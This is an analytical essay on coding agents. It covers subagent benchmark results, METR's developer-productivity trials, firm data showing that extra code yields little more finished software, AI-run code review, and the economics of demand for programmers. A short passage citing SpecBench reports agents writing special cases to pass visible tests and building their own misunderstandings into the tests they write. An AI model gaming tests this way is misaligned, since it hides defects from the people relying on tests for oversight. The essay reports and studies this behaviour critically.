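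| Benchmark | Tasks | Codex with GPT-5.4 | Claude Code with Opus 5 | Kimi Code with Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 100 | 71% → 71% | 83% → 59% | 77% → 59% |
| RepoZero | 150 | 40% → 41% | 43% → 27% | 37% → 39% |
| NL2Repo | 26 | 35% → 58% | 58% → 65% | 58% → 46% |

Small bug fixes leave little work to divide among subagents, so using them could only add delay and confusion. Claude Code took longer with subagents but had the same time limit as without them, so some of its losses may be due to unfinished work. The NL2Repo figures come from 26 tasks, so Codex's large gain there amounts to six tasks.

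The clearest failure is a run by Kimi Code on seqtk, a ProgramBench program that processes biological sequences. The main agent spent the first 17 minutes of a 40-minute run studying the original and writing the shared code. It then assigned 22 commands to 20 subagents in a single batch and waited for all of them to report back, assuming they had up to two hours. Two reported before the deadline, but the main agent did nothing with their work. The other 18 were still running when time ran out, and only five had saved any source files for their commands. The program built successfully but lacked several commands, including its main one, and passed 92 of 440 tests. The main agent could have avoided this by collecting each piece as it arrived or by checking how much time was left.

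Lyu and colleagues found that most of the gain from subagents on ProgramBench came on the hard tasks, and that much of it had little to do with parallel work. On atlas, a tool for managing database structures, a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent stopped once its own checks passed, and its program passed 47 per cent of the hidden tests. With subagents, it passed 77 per cent. Lyu and colleagues then told the single agent to try every command and option of the original program before writing any code, and to check its results against the original before finishing. That raised its score to 75 per cent, for a fraction of the extra cost of using subagents. The newer GPT-6.1 Sol reached 88 per cent alone, and subagents added only 2 points.

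Starting new sessions also helped. In a long session, the conversation fills with old material, and the agent tends to make small edits to the same code with little result. Lyu and colleagues compared one long session with a chain of new sessions that kept the code but not the conversation. The new sessions made faster early progress on all three of the hard tasks tested. Carlini's agents also began every task in a new session.

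The third benefit is better-structured code. Subagents building separate parts produced more files and shorter functions, closer to what the original programmers wrote. On delta, a tool for viewing changes to files, a single agent put nearly everything in one file, and the team ended clearly ahead even at equal cost. This took very long runs. A team run of up to 20 hours with GPT-5.6 Sol cost about $500 on average, compared with less than $20 for a run that ended when the agent stopped on its own.

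These results suggest why dozens of agents could work on Fermat's theorem at once. Each intermediate theorem had a fixed statement, and Lean could check its proof before the others were finished. In the compiler project, the agents used GCC to divide the kernel in a similar way, testing a few files at a time. An independent check can therefore make work easier to divide as well as verify it. Most programs are harder to divide, because changing one part often changes what the others need.

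### Which software has an independent check

The million-line program that Dix described also had such a check, because its agents were translating an existing program. The evidence that large builds succeed only with a check like this is partly circular, because the check is also how outsiders learn that a build succeeded. A company can point to test suites and a working copy of Linux as proof that its agents' compiler works. If agents built an equally good program with nothing to compare it with, outsiders would have little reason to believe that it worked.

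Agents can complete some smaller jobs without a reference program. In Li and colleagues' runs, Claude Opus 5 working alone passed every hidden test on 15 of the 26 NL2Repo tasks, given only a specification. But those specifications list the functions to write, their inputs and examples of their use, which is far more detail than most customers could supply.

Companies are best placed to have agents build a program when it replaces an existing one and should behave the same way. Agents can check a new payroll system against the old one, for example, by running thousands of past payslips through both and comparing the results. Nobody then has to write down everything the old system does, which answers one of the objections to rebuilding software from a specification. Lattner expects AI to end up doing most of the work of rewrites and migrations, which take up a lot of programmers' time.

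Software that follows a published standard may have an official test suite, as compilers, web browsers and encryption libraries do. These programs matter a great deal, but few programmers work on them. The tests also catch only the mistakes they cover. On Multi-step SWE's web-layout task, the public tests missed the agent's mistake.

Most programmers spend their days changing software that a business already uses. They can use the old version to check everything that should stay the same, which is what pass-to-pass tests measure, but it can't show whether the new part is right. If a shop starts offering refunds in instalments, somebody has to decide what happens when a customer returns half an order, because no existing program specifies that. Nearly every decision about a new product is like this.

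A company can write tests for such work, but agents may pass the tests without doing what the company wanted. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) point out in *SpecBench* that when agents write more code than anyone can review, the test suite is the only oversight left. They measure the problem by giving agents a specification and tests that check each feature separately, then running hidden tests that combine the features as a real user would. An agent that wrote special cases to pass the visible tests will fail the hidden ones. If the agent writes the tests itself, it can build its misunderstanding into them, as Qwen did on the mail server.

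Even a good check covers only some of what matters. The agents could use GCC to test whether their compiler's output was correct, but that output was still slow. ProgramBench doesn't measure speed or memory use. Carlini, a former penetration tester (someone companies hire to break into their systems), is uneasy about programmers releasing software they have never personally verified. He writes that passing tests make it easy to assume the job is done, "when this is rarely the case".

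Carlini's project suggests what programmers might do instead of writing code. He spent most of his time finding or building checks, because he thought the agents would solve the wrong problem unless the checks were nearly perfect. Compilers are unusual because other people had already written thousands of good tests for them. For the refund feature, someone who knows the business would have to work out the right answer for each case, and would probably find that the shop had not yet decided some of them.

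## Whether faster coding means more software delivered

Companies buy coding agents to get more finished software, so faster coding helps them only if it leads to that. In 2025 it wasn't clear that AI made experienced programmers faster, and METR's first trial found that it slowed them down. Programmers have probably sped up since then, but at the firms researchers have studied, finished software has increased much less than code.

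### METR's first trial

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested 16 developers on 246 tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed real bugs and features to work on, typically about two hours' work each, and estimated how long every task would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

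Many studies measure productivity by counting lines of code or pull requests. AI can inflate both by writing longer code or splitting the same work into more pieces. METR avoided this problem by having developers define each task before it was randomly assigned to be done with or without AI, and then measuring how long the task took.

Tasks took 19 per cent longer when the developers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20 per cent. Economists had predicted a saving of 39 per cent and machine-learning experts 38 per cent. The developers' mistake about their own work has stayed more relevant than the slowdown, because it is a reason to distrust any survey that asks programmers how much time AI saves them.

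The trial was small, and it tested AI where it had the least to offer, on mature projects with strict standards, worked on by developers who knew the code very well. Only 44 per cent of the developers had used Cursor before. METR checked 20 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including some specific to this setting. Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not hold for later models, and the longest time horizon has since grown from hours to about a working week.

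### Why the second trial failed

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. It covered 143 repositories and more than 800 tasks, again assigning them by coin flip. METR (2026) reported in February that the results were unreliable, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

Some developers refused to take part in METR's study if they had to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without it. One avoided tasks that would take AI two hours and a person 20. Another compared working without AI to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off.

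Developers also left some tasks unfinished when the coin flip ruled out AI, and one developer finished none of those tasks. Others ran agents on several tasks at once, so they couldn't say how long any one task took.

In the raw results, the returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new developers took 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include no effect. METR thinks both results probably understate the gain, because the missing developers and tasks are those people expected AI to help most. It concluded that developers were probably faster with AI in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data gave very weak evidence of how much faster.

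*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found some support for that reading in the same data. AI shortened tasks by about 6 per cent across the whole sample, but by 12 per cent where developers had expected a substantial saving. If the tasks they held back from the experiment were ones they expected AI to shorten even more, the true saving would be larger.

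### What METR has measured since

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, between February and April, and asked separately how AI affected their speed and the value of their work. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may hardly matter to the project. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question.

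Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could look at public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so.

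METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) tries a design that avoids the problem of refusals. Everyone gets the same task and uses AI, but METR randomly assigns each person a model. In this pilot, people had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script, a program that gives an existing model further training, run as fast as possible. They used either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

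The pilot measured how much a better model helped, not how much AI helps compared with no AI. The task also suits agents unusually well because they can time the script after every change to see whether it worked, while most work at a company has no such score.

### More code, but little more finished work

Chen and Stratton followed work at 718 firms from the first line of code to the finished feature. Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, gave them records of about 300 million events, such as code changes, completed tasks and meetings, from January 2021 to March 2026. Because the firms adopted AI at different times, Chen and Stratton compared the change at each firm after adoption with the change over the same period at firms that adopted later or not at all.

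This design, called staggered difference-in-differences, assumes that the adopters would otherwise have developed much like the other firms. Chen and Stratton argue that the dates depend heavily on how long a firm takes over security checks, legal approval and small trials, which has little to do with how fast it is growing. They estimated the effects of AI assistants, which suggest code as a person works, and of agents separately:

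| Measure | Effect of assistants | Effect of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12%, not significant | +30% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5%, not significant | +23% |
| Tasks and projects finished | Small, not significant | Small, not significant; a rise above 12% ruled out |

Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting issues and epics in Jira, a program for tracking work. A firm resolves an issue once the code is in use, and an epic is a whole project or feature. Agents might have led teams to take on bigger issues, so the count could have stayed flat even as output grew. Chen and Stratton therefore used machine learning to predict how long an engineer would need for each issue, and found no change in the average predicted time.

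Pass-through is the share of a gain in coding that appears as more finished software. Even if finished work rose by 12 per cent, the largest increase consistent with the study's results, pass-through would be 40 per cent if coding is measured in lines of code and about half if it is measured in pull requests. The true share could be much lower.

Chen and Stratton trace the loss to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Employment did not change significantly, so they found no sign that firms were using the gain to shrink their teams.

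The study may understate what agents can do now. Its data end in March 2026, a month after Claude Opus 4.6 came out. It also measures adoption at the level of the firm, so the averages include engineers who hardly used the tools. In a related post for Jellyfish, Chen and Stratton counted adoption as starting when a firm began using a business licence for GitHub Copilot or Cursor.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), the source of the GitHub figures that Narayanan and Kapoor use, found a similar pattern among more than 100,000 developers. It compares each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many people who seem not to use AI now may be using it privately. Developers who had adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and agents that work alone wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code. They made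 2.8 times as many commits and 2.5 times as many pull requests, but only 1.3 times as many releases (packaged versions for people to use). The percentage increase in releases was about a sixth of the increase in commits.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces. Three of them, including Apple's App Store, gained more new apps after mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. Either many of the extra apps are poor or people haven't found them yet. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which many programmers work on.

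Data from CircleCI, a service that builds and tests code automatically, point to the same pattern. Across 28 million workflows, activity was heavy in the branches where developers try out changes but flat or falling on the main branch, where finished changes go, according to an article from the technical publisher O'Reilly.

### Amdahl's formula

A large gain in coding can produce a small gain overall even if nothing goes wrong in review. In the 1960s, the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a calculation that they can share. The same formula works for any job with several parts:

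S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that gets faster, s is how many times faster it gets, and S is the speedup of the whole job. Suppose a piece of software takes 100 hours, 30 of them for coding. If coding becomes ten times as fast, it takes 3 hours and the whole job takes 73, which is 1.37 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the other 70 hours would remain, so faster coding alone could never make the job more than 1.43 times as fast. Brooks's calculation is the same formula with s set to infinity.

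The formula assumes that people spend the time they save on the other parts of the job. If agents made coding 1.3 times as fast and engineers spent the saved time this way, output would rise by about 7 per cent, which is consistent with Chen and Stratton's results. But the amount of code would also rise by only about 7 per cent, not 30. The extra lines suggest that engineers used some of the saved time to write more code, or that agents write longer code for the same work. The second explanation is plausible because Orlanski and colleagues found that agents write much more verbose code than people do.

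Slower reviews reduce the gain further. If review is 10 of the 100 hours and takes 30 per cent longer, the gain falls from 7 per cent to 4 per cent. If it takes about 70 per cent longer, the gain disappears.

Companies can also do worse than the formula suggests if the engineers who write code can't take over the later steps. A team that produces changes twice as fast as its two senior reviewers can read them will build up a queue and release no more than before.

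Demirer and colleagues estimated how well extra code can make up for scarce human effort later in the process. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is zero if two inputs are useful only in fixed proportions and rises as one becomes a better replacement for the other. Their estimate was 0.25, which is low. If code X and human effort H count equally, a standard formula with that elasticity gives output as

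Y = (½X^−3 + ½H^−3)^(−1/3)

When code (X) and human effort (H) are both 1, Y is also 1. Doubling the code raises Y to 1.21, and even unlimited code raises it only to 1.26. If Y then goes through another stage with the same formula and unchanged human effort, the 26 per cent gain shrinks to 10 per cent. This is how a huge rise in lines of code can lead to only a modest rise in releases, though the equal weights are a simplification. Agents also help with some of the later stages, so the real gains are larger than in this example.

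### Three agent-workdays for every human one

AI companies often report how much their agents work. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time. Agents running in parallel are counted separately, as are the helpers they start, so one researcher running ten agents for eight hours accounts for ten agent-workdays.

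The figure measures effort, so an agent that spends the night on an approach that fails adds as much to it as one that solves the problem. Subagents also raise the total, though they added little to the results in Lyu and colleagues' tests. People still have to step in. In the six months before the report, researchers intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

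OpenAI does not present the figure as a measure of results. It wrote that overall progress would probably not keep pace with its measures of agent activity, and that agents still did very little high-level planning. Its November follow-up, *The jagged frontier*, lists agent use among the inputs to research. The number of experiments researchers were running, which is closer to a measure of output, was the highest since tracking began in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power.

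Spending on agents has also risen quickly. In August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and by November, according to Udinmwen, the heaviest users had bills of $23,000 a day. A company would need a very large gain in output to justify such spending, but it may be willing to pay for faster results.

Anthropic reports a different measure, the amount of code its staff merge, which in the second quarter of 2026 was eight times the daily rate of 2021 to 2024. Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much research itself has gained (Kwa 2026). Coding is only part of research, so the gain must be less than eightfold, but every economic model Kwa tried put it above twofold. Others at METR disagree. The calculation assumes that today's code is, line for line, as good and as concise as code from before 2025. If half of today's lines are padding, the eightfold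 rise is only fourfold.

### Handing review to machines

The usual reply is that agents can also handle review and release. Demirer told MIT Sloan that companies should find where people spend too much of their time and see how AI can help there. If agents take over the slow steps, past studies of how faster coding affects delivery will be a poor guide to the future.

This has already happened to much of the code review at one company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized firm with several hundred engineers that sells customer-support software. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. The firm set no limit on spending on AI tools. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

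The firm roughly reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. He and colleagues attribute about a 1.5-fold rise to each developer's own use of AI. The rest of the rise happened across all developers at about the same time, so they can't tell how much of it AI caused. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers didn't reach the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. The study doesn't measure the value of the extra code, which may have been small.

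Adopting AI raised a developer's pull requests by 44 per cent in repositories created since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, an increase that wasn't statistically significant. The smaller gain in older repositories fits METR's first trial, whose developers worked on mature projects. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose only about 1.7-fold.

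By the end, the firm had 3.1 times as many pull requests and only 1.5 times as many reviewers. It handled the difference mostly by changing how it reviewed:

| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |

Late in the period, the firm also began to let AI approve some changes without human review. Human review of the rest remained slow. Pull requests that the firm labelled as AI-written took about 20 per cent longer than others to get from the first human review to a merge, even after allowing for their size.

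Code quality did not visibly decline. The share of changes that the firm had to undo fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these crude measures would miss code that works today and is hard to change next year, and they do not cover outages. Xia and Miller found that agents' code needed more upkeep in open-source projects that merged more changes without review.

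He and colleagues regard the firm as close to a best case, since it had generous budgets and many new repositories. Other firms seem to be moving the same way. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites figures on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells tools for analysing developers' work. From each organisation's period of lowest AI use to its period of highest use, the median time in review rose more than fivefold, and the number of pull requests merged without any review rose by 31 per cent. The rise in unreviewed merges could mean that teams trust AI's work more, or that reviewers can't keep up.

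It could also mean that people now review the code somewhere else. Zed, which makes a code editor, has built Delta, a tool in which developers write, check and merge changes inside their conversations with an agent, without pull requests. A developer who reads every line there leaves no record of a review. As more teams work this way, studies based on pull requests will miss more of the checking people do.

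It is also unclear how much automated reviewers catch. Anthropic's automated reviewer would have missed about two thirds of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) cites research in which AI reviewers' comments on agents' pull requests dealt mostly with style rather than deeper problems. It also found that studies disagree on whether projects accept agents' changes more or less often than people's, although many use the same data.

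Even at Anthropic, people still slow down software delivery. According to O'Reilly, Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Claude Code, said in June 2026 that writing code and tests rarely slowed her team any more, but that verification, code review and security had become bottlenecks.

Amdahl's formula gives a rough estimate of the gain from automating the later steps. This table assumes that agents make part of the work ten times as fast and leave the rest unchanged. The last column shows how many people a company would need to produce what 100 produced before.

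| Share of the work that becomes ten times as fast | Speed of the whole job | People needed for the same output |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.37 times | 73 |
| 50% | 1.82 times | 55 |
| 70% | 2.70 times | 37 |
| 90% | 5.26 times | 19 |

Each step that agents take over speeds up delivery more than the one before, because less slow work is left. The small gains that firms saw while agents mostly wrote code are therefore weak evidence against much larger gains once agents also review, test and release it. But the last tenth of the work can limit those gains a great deal, and deciding what to build could easily take up that much. If demand stays the same and 90 per cent of the work goes ten times as fast, a company would still need 19 people where it once had 100, almost twice the 10 implied by Amodei's forecast of a 90 per cent fall.

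## Demand for software and the fate of other trades

A company that needs 19 people where it once needed 100 will still employ all 100 if its customers buy a little over five times as much software. How much more they buy depends on the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by one per cent. Demand is elastic when that figure is above 1 and inelastic when it is below 1.

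### When cheaper production creates jobs

The economist James Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, uses a simple model in which workers' pay is the only cost and competition forces firms to pass on every saving. If each worker produces A times as much as before, each unit takes 1/A of the labour, so the price falls to 1/A of its old level. If demand has a constant elasticity e, customers then buy A^e times as much. Since each worker produces A times as much, the number of jobs changes by a factor of

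A^e / A = A^(e − 1)

Suppose programmers become twice as productive, so A is 2. If e is 0.5, customers buy 1.41 times as much software and employers need only 0.71 times as many programmers. If e is 1.5, customers buy 2.83 times as much and employers need 1.41 times as many. If e is 1, the number of jobs stays the same however productive programmers become.

| Elasticity | Jobs if output per programmer doubles | Jobs if it rises tenfold |
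|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 times | 0.10 times |
| 0.5 | 0.71 times | 0.32 times |
| 1 | unchanged | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 1.41 times | 3.16 times |

In O'Reilly's calculation, programmers become ten times as productive and opportunities grow twentyfold, which implies an elasticity of demand of 1.3. A tenfold productivity gain would produce the 90 per cent fall in demand for engineers that Amodei describes only if the elasticity were zero. At an elasticity of 0.5, the same fall would require a hundredfold gain.

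A has to measure finished software per programmer, not coding speed. Making 30 per cent of the work ten times as fast raises A by a factor of 1.37. The number of jobs then falls by 15 per cent if the elasticity of demand is 0.5 and rises by 17 per cent if it is 1.5.

The elasticity also changes as a product gets cheaper. Bessen explains this by supposing that people have many uses for a product, each worth a different amount to them, and buy it for every use worth more than the price. Say the values are spread evenly between zero and $100. At a price of $80, people buy for a fifth of the uses, and a price cut of 1 per cent adds 4 per cent to sales. At $20 they already buy for four fifths of the uses, and the same cut adds only 0.25 per cent. The elasticity falls below 1 at $50. Employment rises by more than half as the price drops from $80 to $50, then falls back to its starting level by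 $20. Bessen shows that several other common patterns of demand also have such a turning point.

### Where the formula fails for software

Programmers' pay is only part of the price of software, which also covers sales, support, hosting and now the agents themselves. If pay makes up half the price and programmers become twice as productive, the price falls by only a quarter. With a price elasticity of demand of 1.5, customers buy 1.54 times as much, and employers need only 0.77 times as many programmers. The elasticity would have to be about 2.4 to keep everyone employed. Customers' total costs fall by an even smaller percentage than the price, because they also have to connect the software to their other systems and run it. A company with few competitors may also keep the saving as profit, which would give its customers no reason to buy more.

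The formula also treats every unit of software as the same. Companies can use cheaper programming to make a better product instead of a cheaper one, which can keep programmers busy even if the price stays the same. O'Reilly points out that a single frame of a recent Marvel film can take as long to render as the entire first Pixar film, because studios used their faster computers to render realistic fur and water. Agents could also lower quality by filling the market with programs that nobody wants.

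Another assumption is that programmers write all the extra software. Stephan Schmidt (2026), in *Everyone Gets Jevons Paradox Wrong*, agrees with Welsh and Cherny that other people will write much of it, and mentions restaurant owners, coaches and teachers who never employed a developer. (According to the Jevons paradox, people may use more of a resource when they learn to use it more efficiently.) The blogger davidsj, in *Jevons Inversion*, adds that a program with one user doesn't need most of what makes commercial software expensive, such as documentation, support and the capacity to serve thousands of people. In the example where productivity doubles and the elasticity is 1.5, programmers lose the whole gain in jobs if other people write 29 per cent of the software.

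Finally, the formula assumes that a person still does some of the work. Bessen notes that once machines replace workers completely, demand for the product no longer affects employment. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI workers compete with people for jobs. Unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points with an elasticity of 1.5, but by only 0.7 points with an elasticity of 4, because firms then grew enough to give the AI workers new positions instead of people's old ones. The model isn't specific to programming, but it suggests that an elasticity slightly above 1 gives workers little protection if agents can fill whole jobs.

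Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, only one, elevator operator, had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation, according to Bessen. Imas argues in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that a firm has much less reason to pay for technology that automates one of a job's twenty tasks than for technology that automates a job's only task, because it still has to employ someone for the other nineteen. Programmers do many different tasks, which should protect them for now. But one reader of the post replied that such jobs could also vanish abruptly, because once other developers have automated nineteen of the tasks, automating the twentieth pays for itself at once.

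### Estimates of the elasticity

*When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (September 2026) leaves open whether cheaper production will expand total demand for software more than proportionally. The best evidence comes from the growth of the US software industry. In *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, Bessen (2026) calculates that inflation-adjusted software output per developer rose by 150 per cent between 2003 and 2025. Total output grew faster, at about 9.3 per cent a year. Bessen concludes that demand has been elastic for decades and that a further 50 per cent gain in productivity would probably also add jobs.

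If output grew at 9.3 per cent a year throughout, it rose about sevenfold while output per developer rose 2.5-fold, which gives a rough elasticity of 2.1. But this attributes all the growth to lower prices, including growth that came from a larger economy, the spread of the internet and the invention of the smartphone. If demand would have grown by 5 per cent a year with no fall in price, the elasticity is about 1. So the industry's history doesn't show whether the elasticity is above or below 1. Some of the growth in the number of developers may also be relabelling, since the number of people with the title "computer programmer" has been falling for decades.

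If demand grows by g per cent a year for reasons other than price, output per programmer grows by a per cent, and the price elasticity of demand is e, the number of jobs changes by roughly g + (e − 1)a per cent a year. If g is 5 and e is 0.5, jobs grow by 3 per cent a year when productivity grows by 4 per cent, even though demand is inelastic. When productivity grows by 20 per cent, jobs shrink by 5 per cent. Steady job growth in the past is therefore weak evidence about what would happen to jobs if productivity grew much faster.

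Bessen found that productivity growth rose from 3.9 per cent a year before 2022 to 6.0 per cent afterwards. The newer rate is still closer to the first case, and the number of developers continued to rise. He calls the recent data only suggestive, because they cover three years. *AI and Coder Employment* (Crane and Soto, 2026) finds that growth in coding jobs has slowed sharply since ChatGPT came out.

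Economists have estimated the elasticity of demand for cloud computing, a neighbouring market in which companies rent computing power. *Useful Work Can Increase Energy Use* (2026) cites an estimate of 1.2 for Amazon's service in 2013, and newer estimates of about 0.5 and 0.63 to 0.94. The drop fits Bessen's idea that demand becomes less elastic as a market matures, although the studies used different methods. Buyers of software may also behave differently from buyers of computing power.

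### New programs and their users

The supply of new software has jumped. Demirer and colleagues counted 30,000 to 50,000 new iPhone and iPad apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Chrome extensions rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to about 13,000 in 2026. The number of new apps on Google's store fell for years, to 42,000 in January 2025, and has since recovered to about 60,000 a month.

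Few people use the extra apps. The share of new iPhone and iPad apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79 to 86 per cent during 2025. On the Chrome store, the share with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18 to 31 per cent. These counts are weak evidence about the elasticity of demand, because many apps were already free and lower production costs couldn't reduce their price. The limit is probably people's time, since someone who takes up a new app usually spends less time on an old one. So demand for consumer apps may already be nearly satisfied, even if businesses still have many uses for software that they can't yet afford.

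Business software is harder to measure. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) looked for signs that customers now build programs they used to buy. In a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026, 32 per cent of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying at least one product or feature because it could build the same thing with coding agents. The survey didn't cover how much money was involved or whether the replacements worked. In a separate survey of developers by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 77 per cent of those who build software for their own organisation said they write small scripts, and 19 per cent said they were replacing a paid vendor.

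National spending shows no such shift. Software that US firms write for themselves fell from 14.0 per cent of software investment in 2022 to 13.3 per cent in 2025, while purchased packages rose from 46.3 to 49.6 per cent. However, the statistics value in-house software by what firms pay their developers, so the figure wouldn't change if agents let the same developers build twice as much.

Agents can write a large program quickly and still leave it far from replacing a commercial product. In autumn 2026 the open-source Craft project used agents to write rivals to Photoshop, Word, Excel and nine other well-known programs. After 12 days the suite had 2.6 million lines of code, but in their own plans its developers rated the typical application about 50 per cent ready for real work. A company that wanted to use the suite would need someone to finish the applications, or would have to keep paying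 for products such as Photoshop.

Chatbots may do some tasks directly, so that people no longer need software made for them. Someone who wants a paragraph reworded can ask a chatbot and doesn't need a rewording program, whether a person or an AI writes it. Stack Overflow had about 113,000 new questions a month in 2022 and 986 in September 2026. The number had already fallen by more than a third between 2017 and 2022, so AI isn't the only cause, but the site was free, so lower prices could not have brought those users back.

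### Cotton, steel and cars

Bessen tested his model on three American industries with long records. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold. Consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, partly because the population grew, so the mills hired many more people. Steel and car-making went through the same growth later. Bessen then estimated each industry's elasticity near the beginning and end of its record, and describes the results as very rough:

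| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

In 1810, halving the price of cotton cloth would have made people buy more than four times as much. By 1995, halving the price would have raised sales by just over 1 per cent, because people had all the cloth they wanted. American mills that wove cotton and synthetic cloth employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. In steel, the number fell from more than 500,000 to 100,000. Imports explain some of these losses, especially since the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of the decline since the 1950s to technology and changes in demand.

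This comparison is encouraging for programmers in the short term but worrying in the longer term. Software now may be where cotton was in 1850, with many uses still too expensive to serve. But the turning point depends on the price, which could fall much faster for software than it did for cloth. At about 3 per cent a year, the growth rate Bessen gives for 19th-century cotton, a tenfold gain in productivity takes nearly 80 years, so a weaver's grandchildren could choose another trade. If agents brought a tenfold gain in finished software within ten years, software could pass its turning point within a single career. Bessen limits his argument to the next ten or twenty years, because after that markets may become saturated and AI may replace more occupations completely.

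### Weavers, typesetters and comptometer operators

Growth in an industry doesn't necessarily help the people who worked in it before. Handloom weavers lost their living to the power loom in the first half of the nineteenth century, while the factories that replaced them were hiring. The number of mill workers grew for over a century, and handweaving survived as a small craft. Harris Tweed, for example, must by law be handwoven at home in Scotland's Outer Hebrides.

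Wages for the new work also stayed flat or low for most of the first 50 years of industrialisation, according to Bessen's study of the early mills of Lowell, Massachusetts, which O'Reilly draws on. Factory owners kept much of the gain, and workers and managers took decades to learn to use the machines well. Bessen also compared wage records and found that a supposedly unskilled mill worker took about as long to reach full pay as an apprentice weaver had, so the mills did need skill, but a different skill from the weavers'. If programming goes the same way, the total number of jobs could rise while programmers who are good at writing code by hand see their pay fall.

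Typesetting is the nearest precedent for Schmidt's forecast. From the 1880s, the Linotype let an operator at a keyboard cast a whole line of metal type at once. Cheaper printing led to more and longer newspapers, and typesetters did well once they had learned new skills. Then, in the 1970s and 1980s, computers let journalists and designers set their own text, so they no longer needed typesetters. People now produce far more typeset text than ever, but almost nobody does it for a living, and setting metal type by hand survives as a hobby and a small craft.

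Some skills disappear entirely. Carlos Baquero's *The Last Solo Programmers*, in Communications of the ACM, describes the comptometer, a mechanical calculator that let a trained operator press several keys at once and add a column of figures faster than anyone types it today. In the 1920s, comptometer schools trained more than 20,000 operators a year. The world does vastly more arithmetic now, but electronic machines do all of it, and the operators' skill is lost. The formula would have given the wrong answer here, however elastic the demand for arithmetic was, because machines took over every step.

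### What happened after compilers

Programmers themselves have been through a change like this. In the 1950s most of them wrote machine instructions, directly or in assembly language, which gives each instruction a short name. Compilers then took over that work, and the profession grew enormously despite the fivefold gain in productivity that Brooks described. O'Reilly notes that a few people still write compilers, thousands write popular building blocks for other programmers, and tens of millions write web and mobile applications. Assembly language remains a specialty, used mainly for small devices and for code that has to be extremely fast. Optimists about agents expect the profession to grow again in the same way.

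The comparison fails because a compiler follows fixed rules, while an agent guesses at what the user wants. Suppose someone asks for a program that sends a reminder to every customer whose bill is overdue. A compiler stops with an error if the program doesn't define "overdue". An agent will pick a definition, perhaps 30 days after the invoice, and build the program on it. The program may then run without errors but send reminders too early to customers who have 60 days to pay.

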